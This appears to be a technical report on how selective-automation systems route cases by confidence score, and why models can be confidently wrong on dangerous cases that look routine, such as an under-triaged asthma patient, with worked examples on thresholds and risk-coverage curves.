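# Detecting extreme cases that look routine to a model: confidence thresholds and domain-specific signals

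## The problem and the terms it needs

In selective automation, a system handles the cases its machine-learning model is confident about and sends the rest to a person or a stronger model. Typical uses are medical triage, fraud screening and content moderation. This depends on the model being less confident where it is more likely to be wrong, which can fail when a rare, dangerous case has the same visible features as ordinary ones. The model may be as confident about that case as about any other, and the system then acts without anyone reviewing it.

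In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, how soon the fictional patients they described needed care. One patient, described in the supplement, is a 36-year-old with asthma who has wheezed for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. Oxygen saturation is 93–94%. Peak flow, the fastest rate at which the patient can blow air out, is 320 litres a minute against a personal best of 520. The carbon dioxide pressure in the blood is 46 mmHg, slightly above normal. The study's physicians judged that this patient should go to the emergency department now. In most runs the product advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and several of its explanations mentioned that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

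Under-triage means assigning a case less urgency than it needs. The reassuring feature in the asthma case is real, but it describes the patient's current state, and the danger is that the attack will get worse. Fast breathing normally lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level during an asthma attack suggests that the patient is tiring. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health mentioned the carbon dioxide as an early warning and then discounted it. But it sent every patient with a textbook stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis or aortic dissection to the emergency department. Ramaswamy, quoted in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, said that the product struggled "where the danger is not immediately obvious".

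The findings in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) weaken this example. The researchers ran the study's patient descriptions through six other models, and the results varied with the model and the answer format. The physician who audited a sample of the answers did not agree with the emergency label for the asthma patient.

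### Acting and referring

ChatGPT Health gives its answer straight to the user. A selective system adds a router, the component that decides whether the system handles a case automatically or refers it, and to whom. Referral means sending the case to a person or a stronger model. In the simplest design the model produces two things for a case *x*: an output, such as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", and a confidence score *s(x)*, a number expressing how sure the model is of that output. The router compares the score with a confidence threshold *t*:

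- if *s(x)* ≥ *t*, the system acts on the output;
- if *s(x)* < *t*, the router refers the case.

Some systems chain several such steps, so that a small model refers cases to a larger one, and the larger one refers cases to a person. Each step uses the same rule.

Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles automatically, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If a clinic receives 1,000 messages a day, 800 of them clear the confidence threshold, and the model is wrong on 16 of those, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 2%.

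Selective risk counts every error equally, so it is 2% whether the errors are sixteen slightly over-cautious answers or fifteen of those and one missed respiratory failure. Dangerous cases therefore require a separate measure called sensitivity, or recall, which is the share of extreme cases that a signal catches. If ten of the clinic's messages describe emergencies and the router refers seven of them, its sensitivity is 70%, even if its selective risk is low.

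ChatGPT Health answered everyone directly, so its coverage was 100%. A router should intercept errors like the one in the asthma patient's case, but whether it would have intercepted that one depends on the score.

### Kinds of confidence score

A classifier, a model that chooses among fixed categories, usually gives the probability of its top category as its confidence score. The network computes a raw number *z* for each category and converts these numbers to probabilities with the softmax function, *p(k)* = exp(*z(k)*) / Σ exp(*z(j)*), where the sum is over all categories. If the probabilities for the four urgency levels are 0.01, 0.04, 0.88 and 0.07 (invented figures), the score is 0.88. The probabilities always add up to one across the listed categories, so none is left for the possibility that the input fits no category or is unlike anything in the training data.

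Ensemble disagreement measures how far the outputs of several models diverge. Engineers might train five models on the same task, using different random starting points or different samples of the data. The simplest score is the share of models that chose the most common answer, so a four-to-one split scores 0.8. This method exposes answers that depended on chance details of a single training run. It helps less when cases are missing from the data, because models trained on the same records can all lack those cases and make the same mistake.

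Language models write their output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each token. A token-probability score combines these probabilities. Multiplying them penalises long answers, so a common choice is the geometric mean, the exponential of the average log probability. When the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter is enough. In free prose, the score mixes uncertainty about the content with uncertainty about the wording. For example, a model may divide probability between "be seen today" and "see a doctor within hours", although they are nearly the same advice.

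An operator can measure agreement across samples without access to a model's internal numbers. The operator asks the same question several times with some randomness switched on and calculates the share of runs that give the most common answer. The asthma patient shows how this measure can mislead. Ramaswamy and colleagues submitted 16 variants of a symptoms-only version of the case, changing the patient's race, sex and circumstances, and 15 of the 16 answers were "within 24–48 hours". The variants are only roughly equivalent to repeated samples, but if we treat them that way, there was 94% agreement on an answer that the study counted as under-triage.

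The easiest score to obtain is a stated percentage, which the model writes when the prompt asks how confident it is. The ChatGPT Health test asked for one between 0 and 100% at the end of each answer. The model generates this figure as text, and it need not match the probabilities with which the model produced the answer.

All five kinds can be useful. Blurred images, incomplete messages and cases near the border between two categories often receive lower scores, and a router that refers them removes many errors. One way to judge the scores is by their calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. When a calibrated model gives outputs a score of 0.9, nine in ten of them are right. But calibration is a property of the whole group, so a model can be wrong on every emergency it scores at 0.9 and still be calibrated overall, if it is right often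 enough on the routine cases with the same score.

### Rare, extreme, ambiguous and out-of-distribution

In this report, an extreme case is one at the far end of the scale that matters for the decision, such as urgency or financial loss, where routine handling does serious harm. Discussions of "edge cases" often confuse being extreme in this sense with being rare, containing an extreme value, being ambiguous, or lying outside the training distribution. A case can have any of these properties without the others, and each calls for a different remedy.

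A rare condition is one that occurs infrequently, but it can still belong to the training distribution. A condition that accounts for one case in 10,000 will appear about 100 times in a training set of a million (again invented figures), which places it in the tail of the distribution. A model that gets all 100 wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of overall accuracy. A model can therefore get an extreme case wrong even when the case lies well inside the distribution, and a check for unfamiliar inputs would not reveal the error.

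An extreme value is a single measurement far from the usual range. The asthma patient has none. Her carbon dioxide pressure of 46 mmHg is barely raised, and her oxygen saturation is only moderately low. The case is dangerous because these values occur together and the patient has responded poorly to the inhaler. Conversely, a resting heart rate of 38 is an extreme value but may be harmless in a healthy endurance cyclist (an invented patient). A filter that checks each measurement against its own limits can miss the asthma case and stop the cyclist's.

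In an ambiguous case, more than one answer is defensible. *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, the document that justifies the correct answers in the ChatGPT Health test, gives the example of a 45-year-old whose left arm went numb twice within a week, for about 15 minutes each time. These symptoms suggest a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain that can precede a stroke. The study accepted both "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", because the right choice depends on whether a specialist clinic can see the patient by the next day, which the model cannot know. The model should have low confidence in such a case and refer it to someone who can resolve it by phoning the clinic.

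Ramaswamy and colleagues use "edge" only for these ambiguous cases and class the asthma patient as "clear". The auditing physician's dissent makes that classification less certain. If competent clinicians disagree about how urgently the patient needs care, the case is to that extent ambiguous too. A team testing its own system has to settle such disagreements before it can count the system's misses.

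An out-of-distribution input is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data, but the research literature usually uses the term more narrowly. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for methods that detect such inputs, defines the distribution by labels for most tasks, so an out-of-distribution image shows something that belongs to none of the training categories. By that definition, the asthma patient is in distribution as long as the training data included emergencies, because "emergency department now" is one of the available answers. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, adds a wider definition that covers inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". A designer can use that definition to rule that a model should never handle severe asthma alone, but the rule has to come from medical knowledge, not the training data.

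Out-of-distribution inputs are "near" if they resemble the training data and "far" if they do not. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) gives the wolf as a near category for a model that recognises dogs. Far inputs usually differ in style as well as content. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on handwritten digits that receives colour photographs of animals and vehicles. *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples* (2023) notes that researchers generally consider near inputs harder to detect.

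*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* goes further by defining "adjacent" inputs as those that share as many features as possible with the training data, such as the same face with a different expression. Many detection methods do well on the usual near and far benchmarks, but the paper argues that those benchmarks give insufficient assurance of safety where the overlap may be this large. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that, under suitable conditions, a method with enough data can learn to detect far inputs almost as well as the best detector available. That guarantee can disappear where the training and out-of-distribution data overlap, as they may for near inputs.

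### The cell that matters

Cases differ in whether they look routine and whether they are routine. The examples below come from the ChatGPT Health test, and the comments describe what a selective system would do with each one if its scores reflected how routine the case looked.

| | Is routine | Is extreme |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks routine** | Sore throat for three days, slight fever, able to eat and drink. The system handles it automatically, correctly. | Worsening asthma in a patient who still speaks in full sentences. The system handles it automatically, and the patient waits a day or two. |
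| **Looks unusual** | Harmless blood in the urine after exercise. The router refers it, at the cost of a reviewer's time. | Stroke with sudden symptoms on one side of the body. The router refers it, or the model recognises the emergency itself. |

The subject here is the top right cell, "looks routine, is extreme", which contains look-alike cases. A look-alike case is an extreme or out-of-distribution case whose features, as the model represents them, resemble those of routine cases. The model's representation matters because a neural network converts each input into a long list of numbers. Two patients whom a doctor would tell apart at once can end up with similar lists, and two who look alike to a doctor can end up with very different ones. The table sorts patients by how they look to a person, so it can only suggest which ones a given model will confuse. The team that runs the model has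 to test it to find out which ones it does confuse.

Three families of signals are available to the router, and each corresponds to a different question about the case.

Confidence scores indicate how sure a model is, and they work best for ambiguous cases. An extreme case that looks routine can go undetected if its score clears the threshold, even if the score is not unusually high.

A distance score measures how far an input lies from the training data, usually in the model's internal representation. The router compares this score with a separate threshold, which can expose an unfamiliar input even when the model is confident. The asthma patient's case, a 36-year-old with a wheeze and an inhaler, is probably familiar to a model trained on medical text, so there is little reason to expect a large distance.

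An edge signal is a feature or rule that someone has chosen from knowledge of the domain to identify cases that experts treat as dangerous and the model should not handle alone. For asthma, it might be repeated use of a rescue inhaler without full relief, or any raised carbon dioxide reading during an attack. Either rule would have referred the patient in the example whatever the model's confidence, and a fixed rule still applies when an explanation dismisses a warning sign, as the product's did. The drawbacks are that such rules also refer patients who would have recovered at home and cover only the dangers that someone thought to write down.

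## Why a model can be most confident on an extreme case

An extreme case can clear the confidence threshold for several reasons. The model may extrapolate a trend beyond the data that supported it, or represent the case the same way as routine ones. The fact that makes the case dangerous may be missing from the input. The model may also pull an unfamiliar extreme back towards values common in its training data. Only extrapolation makes confidence rise as a case becomes more extreme. The other mechanisms tend to leave it about the same as on routine cases.

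### A trend that continues past the data

Suppose a hospital predicts infection from body temperature alone (an invented example). It fits a logistic model, which computes the log-odds of an outcome as a straight-line function of the input. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that the outcome occurs divided by the probability that it does not. The fitted line is

log-odds of infection = 2.5 × (temperature in °C − 38).

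The model's confidence in "no infection" is then 1 / (1 + exp(log-odds)).

| Temperature | Log-odds of infection | Confidence in "no infection" | Router with a threshold of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 °C | 0 | 50% | Refers |
| 37 °C | −2.5 | 92.4% | Refers |
| 36 °C | −5 | 99.3% | Handles automatically |
| 34 °C | −10 | 99.995% | Handles automatically |

The router refers the patient with a normal temperature and lets the one at 34 °C through. Yet a low temperature can accompany sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The score at 34 °C implies that only about one such patient in 22,000 has an infection. If nearly all the training patients had temperatures between 36 and 40 °C, the data can't support that figure. The model produces it because it has a single coefficient for temperature, so it counts every further degree of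 cooling as more evidence against infection.

This goes wrong when the true relationship changes direction outside the range that the training data covers well and the model has no term to represent the change. An extra term for low temperatures would help if the training data included enough cold patients to estimate it. A decision tree, which splits patients at fixed cut-offs, would give everyone below its lowest cut-off the same score, so its confidence would at least stop rising.

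Confidence in the example is lowest at 38 °C, where the model switches from one answer to the other, and increases with distance from that boundary on either side. Neural classifiers have the same property. Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, an unfinished preprint, gives a bound that is easy to check. The last layer of a standard classifier computes the raw number for each category as a linear function of the features before it. The winning category's lead over any rival is therefore proportional to the distance from the boundary between the two. If a case lies at least a distance *δ* from the nearest boundary, its top probability is at least

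exp(*ρδ*) / (exp(*ρδ*) + *n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of categories and *ρ* is the smallest distance between the weight vectors of any two categories. For one image classifier with ten categories, Yousefzadeh calculates *ρ* = 0.876, so any input at least 5.07 units from a boundary receives at least 90% confidence. The formula has no term for distance from the training data. In that classifier the training examples occupy a region 10.4 units across, in a feature space that measures 110 units across. The bound applies everywhere in that space, although it cannot show how many real inputs would land outside the training region.

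### ReLU networks far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large class of neural networks eventually behaves like the temperature model. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off for a given input. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so its layers reduce to one linear formula, *z* = *Vx* + *a*, where *x* is the input, *z* is the list of raw numbers for the categories, *V* is a matrix and *a* is a list of constants. A finite network has finitely many patterns, so it is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with one linear formula.

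The proof multiplies every feature of an input by a factor *α* and lets *α* grow.

1. The scaled input moves outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the line cannot leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must end up in one and stay there.
2. In that last region, the raw number for category *k* is *α*(*v(k)* · *x*) + *a(k)*, where *v(k)* is the *k*-th row of *V*. The category with the largest *v(k)* · *x* moves ahead of the others, and its lead grows in proportion to *α*.
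3. Because softmax takes exponentials of the raw numbers, a lead that grows without limit drives the top probability towards 1.

The theorem covers the usual fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and it holds for almost every direction in which an input can grow. It requires that no region's matrix *V* have two identical rows, because two categories could then stay tied. Hein and colleagues consider such a tie very unlikely in a normally trained network. More seriously, the theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values and body temperatures cannot. For real inputs, it therefore describes a tendency, and only a test can show how soon that tendency appears.

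Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. This pushed pixel values outside the valid range. But when the researchers forced them back into it, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still received more than 95% confidence, depending on the network. The effect can therefore occur among valid inputs, though this kind of noise is very different from anything a clinic or bank would receive.

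The theorem also doesn't specify which category receives the high confidence. If a triage model's confidence in "emergency department now" approaches 1 as symptoms worsen, the model is confident and right. High confidence can cause harm only if the formula in the outer region favours the routine answer, as it does in the temperature model at 34 °C.

Few patients have every measurement scaled up at once. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) lets one feature grow while the others stay fixed, which is closer to a patient with one abnormal reading. It proves that the network's probabilities settle at fixed values if the matrix *V* in the outer region has no zero entries. If the column of *V* for the growing feature also has no repeated entries, a single network's confidence approaches 1.

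The same paper extends the argument to ensembles and to Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with randomly chosen units switched off. It covers the variance of the predictions across ensemble members or dropout runs, the entropy of their average, and an estimate of how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement among them. All of these scores settle at a constant as readings become more extreme, though that constant need not indicate high confidence. Ulmer and Cinà suspect that it depends on how much the members disagree. In their plots of an artificial two-category problem, an ensemble trained to encourage diversity showed less of the effect.

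Neither proof applies directly to a language model that reads a patient's message. Text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be scaled up like numbers, and Ulmer and Cinà note that their reasoning doesn't apply to categorical features. They also left open whether it extends to GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that is common in language models. The mechanisms below are more likely to explain high confidence on extreme cases in a product such as ChatGPT Health.

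### Cases that share a representation

A model's output depends on a case only through the model's representation of it, so two cases with the same representation receive the same output and the same score. Suppose that 1,000 cases share a representation *r*, and that 990 of them are routine and 10 are extreme (invented figures). The correct probability for the group is

P(routine | *r*) = 990 / (990 + 10) = 0.99.

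Ordinary training leads the model to this value. If it assigns probability *p* to "routine", the standard logarithmic penalty over the group is −990 ln *p* − 10 ln(1 − *p*). The penalty is smallest when 990/*p* = 10/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.99. The model then labels all 1,000 cases routine with 99% confidence. It is right 99% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong on all 10 extreme cases.

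A confidence threshold at or below 99% passes the whole group, and a higher one refers the whole group. Recalibration does not help, because cases with equal scores would still have equal scores afterward, and more data of the same kind would not change the proportions. An ensemble could help only if some of its members represented the ten emergencies differently from the other 990 cases. The score is still useful for deciding about the whole group. If one missed emergency in a hundred cases is too many, the team can refer all 1,000.

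In practice, representations are more often close than identical, so scores differ slightly. Training can bring representations close because a classifier needs to keep only the information that helps separate the labels. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes feature collapse, in which such models can discard so much of their input that unfamiliar inputs have the same features as familiar ones.

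van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate it with two clusters of points on a plane. An ordinary network trained to tell the clusters apart squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an unrelated area landed on top of one cluster. Any score calculated from those features, including a distance score, would treat that point as familiar.

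The same researchers tested the effect on images. They put a Gaussian process on top of a neural network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty normally grows with distance from its training points. The researchers checked whether this uncertainty could distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers. They measured this with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random house number receives a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 photograph, with 0.5 being chance.

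With an ordinary network, one version of the method classified 93.6% of the familiar photographs correctly, but its AUROC was 0.498, about the same as chance, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem. The AUROC rose to 0.959 with a network that kept distances between features within fixed multiples of the distances between inputs. A second version improved from 0.876 to 0.958, so ordinary training had not completely collapsed its features. The constrained and unconstrained networks had different designs, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain.

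A constraint like this preserves differences in proportion to their size in the input, which may not match their importance. An extreme case that differs from a routine one by a few units of carbon dioxide can therefore remain close to it. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates feature collapse to neural collapse, in which a network maps inputs of the same category to similar or identical features. Mild and severe forms of a disease can then become nearly indistinguishable if they share a label.

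In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied subgroups that a dataset's labels do not distinguish. One example was pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall can make the lung collapse. They examined an existing model trained on a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, each labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and found that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out.

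Chest drains were visible in 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set. The model's overall AUROC, the probability that it ranks an image with the condition above one without it, was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and only 0.77 for those without. Patients without a drain are the ones in danger, because nobody has treated them yet.

Rarity alone does not explain such failures. In a separate set of bone and joint X-rays, metal hardware appeared in only 11% of the abnormal images, yet it was easier to detect than abnormalities in general (AUROC 0.98 versus 0.91). Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found poor results where a subgroup was uncommon, had unreliable labels, differed only subtly from normal images or lacked a misleading cue such as the drain. Their model caught 98.1% of all hip fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones, missing about four of 38.

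These are measures of accuracy and do not show how confident the model was on the images it missed. The model's internal features still partly distinguished pneumothorax images with drains from those without, although the final classification did not use this difference well. When the researchers grouped the images automatically by these features, drains appeared in 84% of the group with few errors and 17% of the group with many. The same method failed to separate the subgroups of bone and joint X-rays.

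A team's records may not identify the relevant subgroup. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures do not always match the categories developers have recorded. For example, a breakdown by age and sex would miss failures that depend on artefacts of a particular hospital.

### A decisive fact that is not in the input

A better representation cannot recover a fact missing from the model's input. The missing fact is often a trend over time. Suppose two patients have a haemoglobin level of 11 g/dL, which is slightly low. One has had that level for years, while the other had 14 the day before and may be bleeding internally. If the input contains only the latest reading, it is identical for both patients.

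The model's best estimate then averages over the histories it cannot distinguish. Let 98% of patients with this reading be stable, with a 0.1% chance of an emergency, and let 2% have a rapid fall, with a 40% chance:

P(emergency | input) = 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.40 ≈ 0.009.

The model labels both patients "not an emergency" with 99.1% confidence. A good model that also had the previous day's reading would be only 60% confident in that answer for the second patient, and most routers would refer the case. This error occurs only when the missing fact is decisive and can't be inferred from the rest of the input. A blank in a field that staff usually fill in is less dangerous, because the model can learn to lower its confidence when the field is blank. If the form has no field for the previous day's reading, the model has no such signal.

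A team can show an expert exactly the input that the model received to find out whether the input lacked information or the model represented it poorly. If the expert cannot recognise the danger either, the team needs another measurement, the patient's history or a follow-up question. Missing information does not explain the case of ChatGPT Health's asthma patient, because the description included the warning signs.

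### Extremes pulled towards the familiar

The temperature model continues its trend indefinitely, but a network can instead pull its predictions for an extreme situation back into the range of its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this by training FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on a reconstruction of global weather from 1979 to 2015 with strong storms removed. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre.

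One version of the training data omitted every sample with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics, which removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. A control version of the same size omitted samples at random and kept the strong storms. The researchers trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, in which pressure fell below 970 hPa.

Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles an hour within a day in 2023. For each kind of training data, the researchers ran 255 forecasts of the storm, combining five networks with 51 slightly different starting conditions. Nearly all the forecasts from the control networks fell below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and stayed above 980 hPa for the full five days. Results for the other storms were generally the same. The networks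 trained without strong storms predicted weakening even when a forecast started from a storm that was already very strong.

The networks trained without strong storms predicted ordinary weather and weaker cyclones as well as the others did, so a routine evaluation would not have exposed the weakness. The control networks show that the smaller amount of training data was not the cause. Sun and colleagues write that the network predicts a moderate storm while "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate".

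This experiment compares predicted pressures with actual ones. It does not measure confidence, and FourCastNet does not output a confidence score. The 255 forecasts for Lee form a rough ensemble, but none of them reached Category 5, so none would have alerted a forecaster to a storm that strong. A triage model that similarly treated an unfamiliar emergency as a moderate case would probably be as confident as it is on moderate cases, but this is an inference from the weather result.

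Networks are better at predicting extreme cases missing from one region when the training data contain comparable cases from elsewhere. When strong storms were removed from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, networks could still predict that storms there would intensify. For three of 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. Storms outside the tropics did not help the networks generalise, even though their pressures were just as low, because different physical processes drive them.

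Later results are more favourable for models that had strong storms in their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three recent AI models with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF, on 178 cyclones in all. These AI models produce many possible forecasts, so the study could assess uncertainty as well as accuracy. One of them, FGN, gave better probabilistic forecasts of a storm's position than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms on which the two were compared. But FGN and a second AI model, GenCast, still tended to underestimate peak winds, and the spread of their forecasts had calibration errors.

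Part of this bias may come from the historical reconstruction that the models learned from, which understates the peak winds of cyclones. After further training on a different dataset, FGN and GenCast still predicted intensities close to those in the reconstruction. A triage model whose training records understate severity could develop the same bias, however many emergencies the records contain.

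Results are less favourable for record-breaking weather. Chalumeau and colleagues acknowledge substantial shortcomings in earlier evaluations. One of these, by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), is listed in the references of *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. Storms can also be extreme in their path. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, another AI model, beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall but did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly.

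### Whether confidence is really "highest"

Even in the temperature model, confidence depends on the direction in which a case is extreme. At 41 °C the model predicts infection with 99.9% confidence, and it is probably right. Suppose the hospital adds heart rate to the model, so that every 10 beats a minute above 90 raises the log-odds of infection by 1 (also an invented figure). A patient at 36 °C with a heart rate of 130 has log-odds of −5 + 4 = −1, and confidence in "no infection" is 73%. This patient may be seriously ill, but the low temperature lowers the log-odds while the high heart rate raises them. The case ends up close to the boundary, so the router refers it. At 34 °C with the same heart rate, confidence in "no infection" rises to 99.8%.

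When the cause is a shared representation or a missing fact, extreme cases get the highest confidence scores only if they are mixed in with the routine cases the model is most confident about.

Some models are designed to become less confident as an input gets farther from the training data. A radial basis function network, which Hein and colleagues contrast with ReLU networks, adds up contributions from the training examples, and each contribution shrinks towards zero as the input moves away from that example. When an input is far from every training example, each category's raw number is close to zero and softmax divides the probability evenly, so a model with four urgency levels would give each one 25%. A Gaussian process also becomes uncertain away from its data, unless the features collapse, meaning that unfamiliar inputs get the same features as familiar ones. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*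 (2021) shows that constraining the features can prevent this overlap in its test.

Ordinary networks are also usually less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. The table gives results from Hein and colleagues for a network trained on CIFAR-10. "Share accepted" is the proportion of images on which the network's confidence is above a threshold set low enough to accept 95% of the familiar ones. The last two columns give results for the same network design after extra training to give low confidence on noise.

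| Images | Mean confidence, ordinary training | Share accepted | Mean confidence, extra training | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | 95% | 94.8% | 95% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 78.3% | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 76.4% | 71.5% | 76.4% | 71.1% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 81.8% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

After ordinary training, mean confidence is lower on every unfamiliar set, so models are not always most confident on unfamiliar inputs. But the lower average gives little protection, because more than 70% of the images in each unfamiliar set still pass the threshold. The extra training solves the problem for noise and greatly reduces it for house numbers, but it changes almost nothing for CIFAR-100, whose photographs most resemble the training images. The figures cannot show how confident a triage model would be on emergencies, because these images are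 unfamiliar but not dangerous.

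## Setting a confidence threshold and knowing what it guarantees

Raising a confidence threshold reduces errors but increases referrals, so a team has to decide how much weight to give each before it can choose a threshold well. Chow (1957) treated this as a decision problem for machines that read printed characters, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow's rule, which grew out of that work, is still the usual starting point.

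### From costs to a threshold

Let an error cost *E* and a referral cost *R*, in the same units, and let *p* be the probability that the model's top category is right. If the system handles the case automatically, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *E*. If the router refers the case, the cost is *R*. Referral is therefore cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × *E* > *R*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *R*/*E*.

Suppose a clinic estimates that a referral costs £5 of a nurse's time and an error costs £100 (all the costs in this section are invented). Its confidence threshold is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95, and it only needs to know whether the model's confidence in a case is above or below that. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a referral costs a fifth as much as an error, so the threshold is 0.8. At that threshold, predictions with probabilities of 0.88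 and 0.96 are both accepted.

Given a threshold, the formula also shows how much worse an error would have to be than a referral to justify it. The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Confidence Thresholding* describes a system that acts alone above 95% confidence, may add checks or human review between 70% and 95%, and applies extensive oversight below 70%. A team that copies round numbers like these is implicitly deciding how much worse an error is than a referral. Acting alone above 95% makes sense if an error is 20 times as bad, while acting alone above 70% would make sense if it were only about three times as bad.

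Using the same cost for every error suits extreme cases poorly, because missing an emergency is far worse than sending someone to hospital unnecessarily. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general rule, which is to refer a case when the expected loss from the model's best answer exceeds the cost of referral. Suppose a missed emergency costs £1,000, a false alarm costs £20, and the model gives a patient a 1% probability of being an emergency and a 99% probability of being routine. The best answer is "routine", with an expected loss of £10, so the patient should be referred if referral costs less than £10.

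| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Treat as routine | 0.01 × £1,000 = £10 |
| Treat as an emergency | 0.99 × £20 = £19.80 |
| Refer | £5 |

The clinic should refer this patient, although 99% confidence is above the 95% threshold it calculated from a single error cost. With these costs, it should refer anyone whose probability of an emergency is between 0.5% and 75%. Above 75%, sending the patient straight to the emergency department has a lower expected cost.

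This makes the rule much more cautious about emergencies, but it still depends on the model's probabilities. If the model gives a real emergency only a 0.1% probability of being one, the expected cost of treating it as routine is £1, so the system handles the case automatically.

Many teams can't assign a numerical loss to a missed emergency or a referral. They can instead set a maximum selective risk and maximize coverage within that limit, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, a threshold on expected loss, except that the router may have to choose at random among cases exactly on the threshold.

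Chow's rule minimises referrals for a given error rate, but only if the probabilities are correct. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, points out that the rule also assumes the model knows every possible category. When both conditions hold, the only reason to refer a case is ambiguity between known categories. A case that belongs to none of them needs a separate test, known as a distance reject.

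Real models estimate probabilities with some error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that this error makes Chow's rule suboptimal and proposes a separate threshold for each category. For example, a triage team could require a higher score for "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" than for "emergency department now".

### Drawing the risk-coverage curve

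Because the probabilities are estimates, the team should check any threshold on held-out data, which are labelled cases the model did not see in training. The team sorts these cases by confidence score and lowers the threshold one case at a time, recording coverage and selective risk at each step. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. If the score is useful, selective risk is low at low coverage and rises as the system accepts less confident cases. The team then picks the point on the curve that suits its costs or target.

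Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, drew such curves for image classifiers, using the top probability as the score. They then set thresholds for several target error rates and measured the results on held-out images. Their datasets included CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and the much larger ImageNet. In the "top five" version of the ImageNet task, an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

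| Task | Coverage at 2% target | Measured error | Coverage at 5% target | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 1.5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.3% | 1.9% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet, best guess | 25.9% | 1.6% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet, top five | 59.4% | 1.9% | 88.5% | 4.6% |

The thresholds met their targets, but the share of images each network had to refer varied greatly. Without a threshold, the CIFAR-10 network was wrong on about 6.5% of images. Referring 15% of them cut its error rate on the rest to 2%. The CIFAR-100 network had to refer almost 79% to reach the same rate. If a team's model is weak, the threshold it wants may leave few cases to automate.

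### Bounding the selective risk

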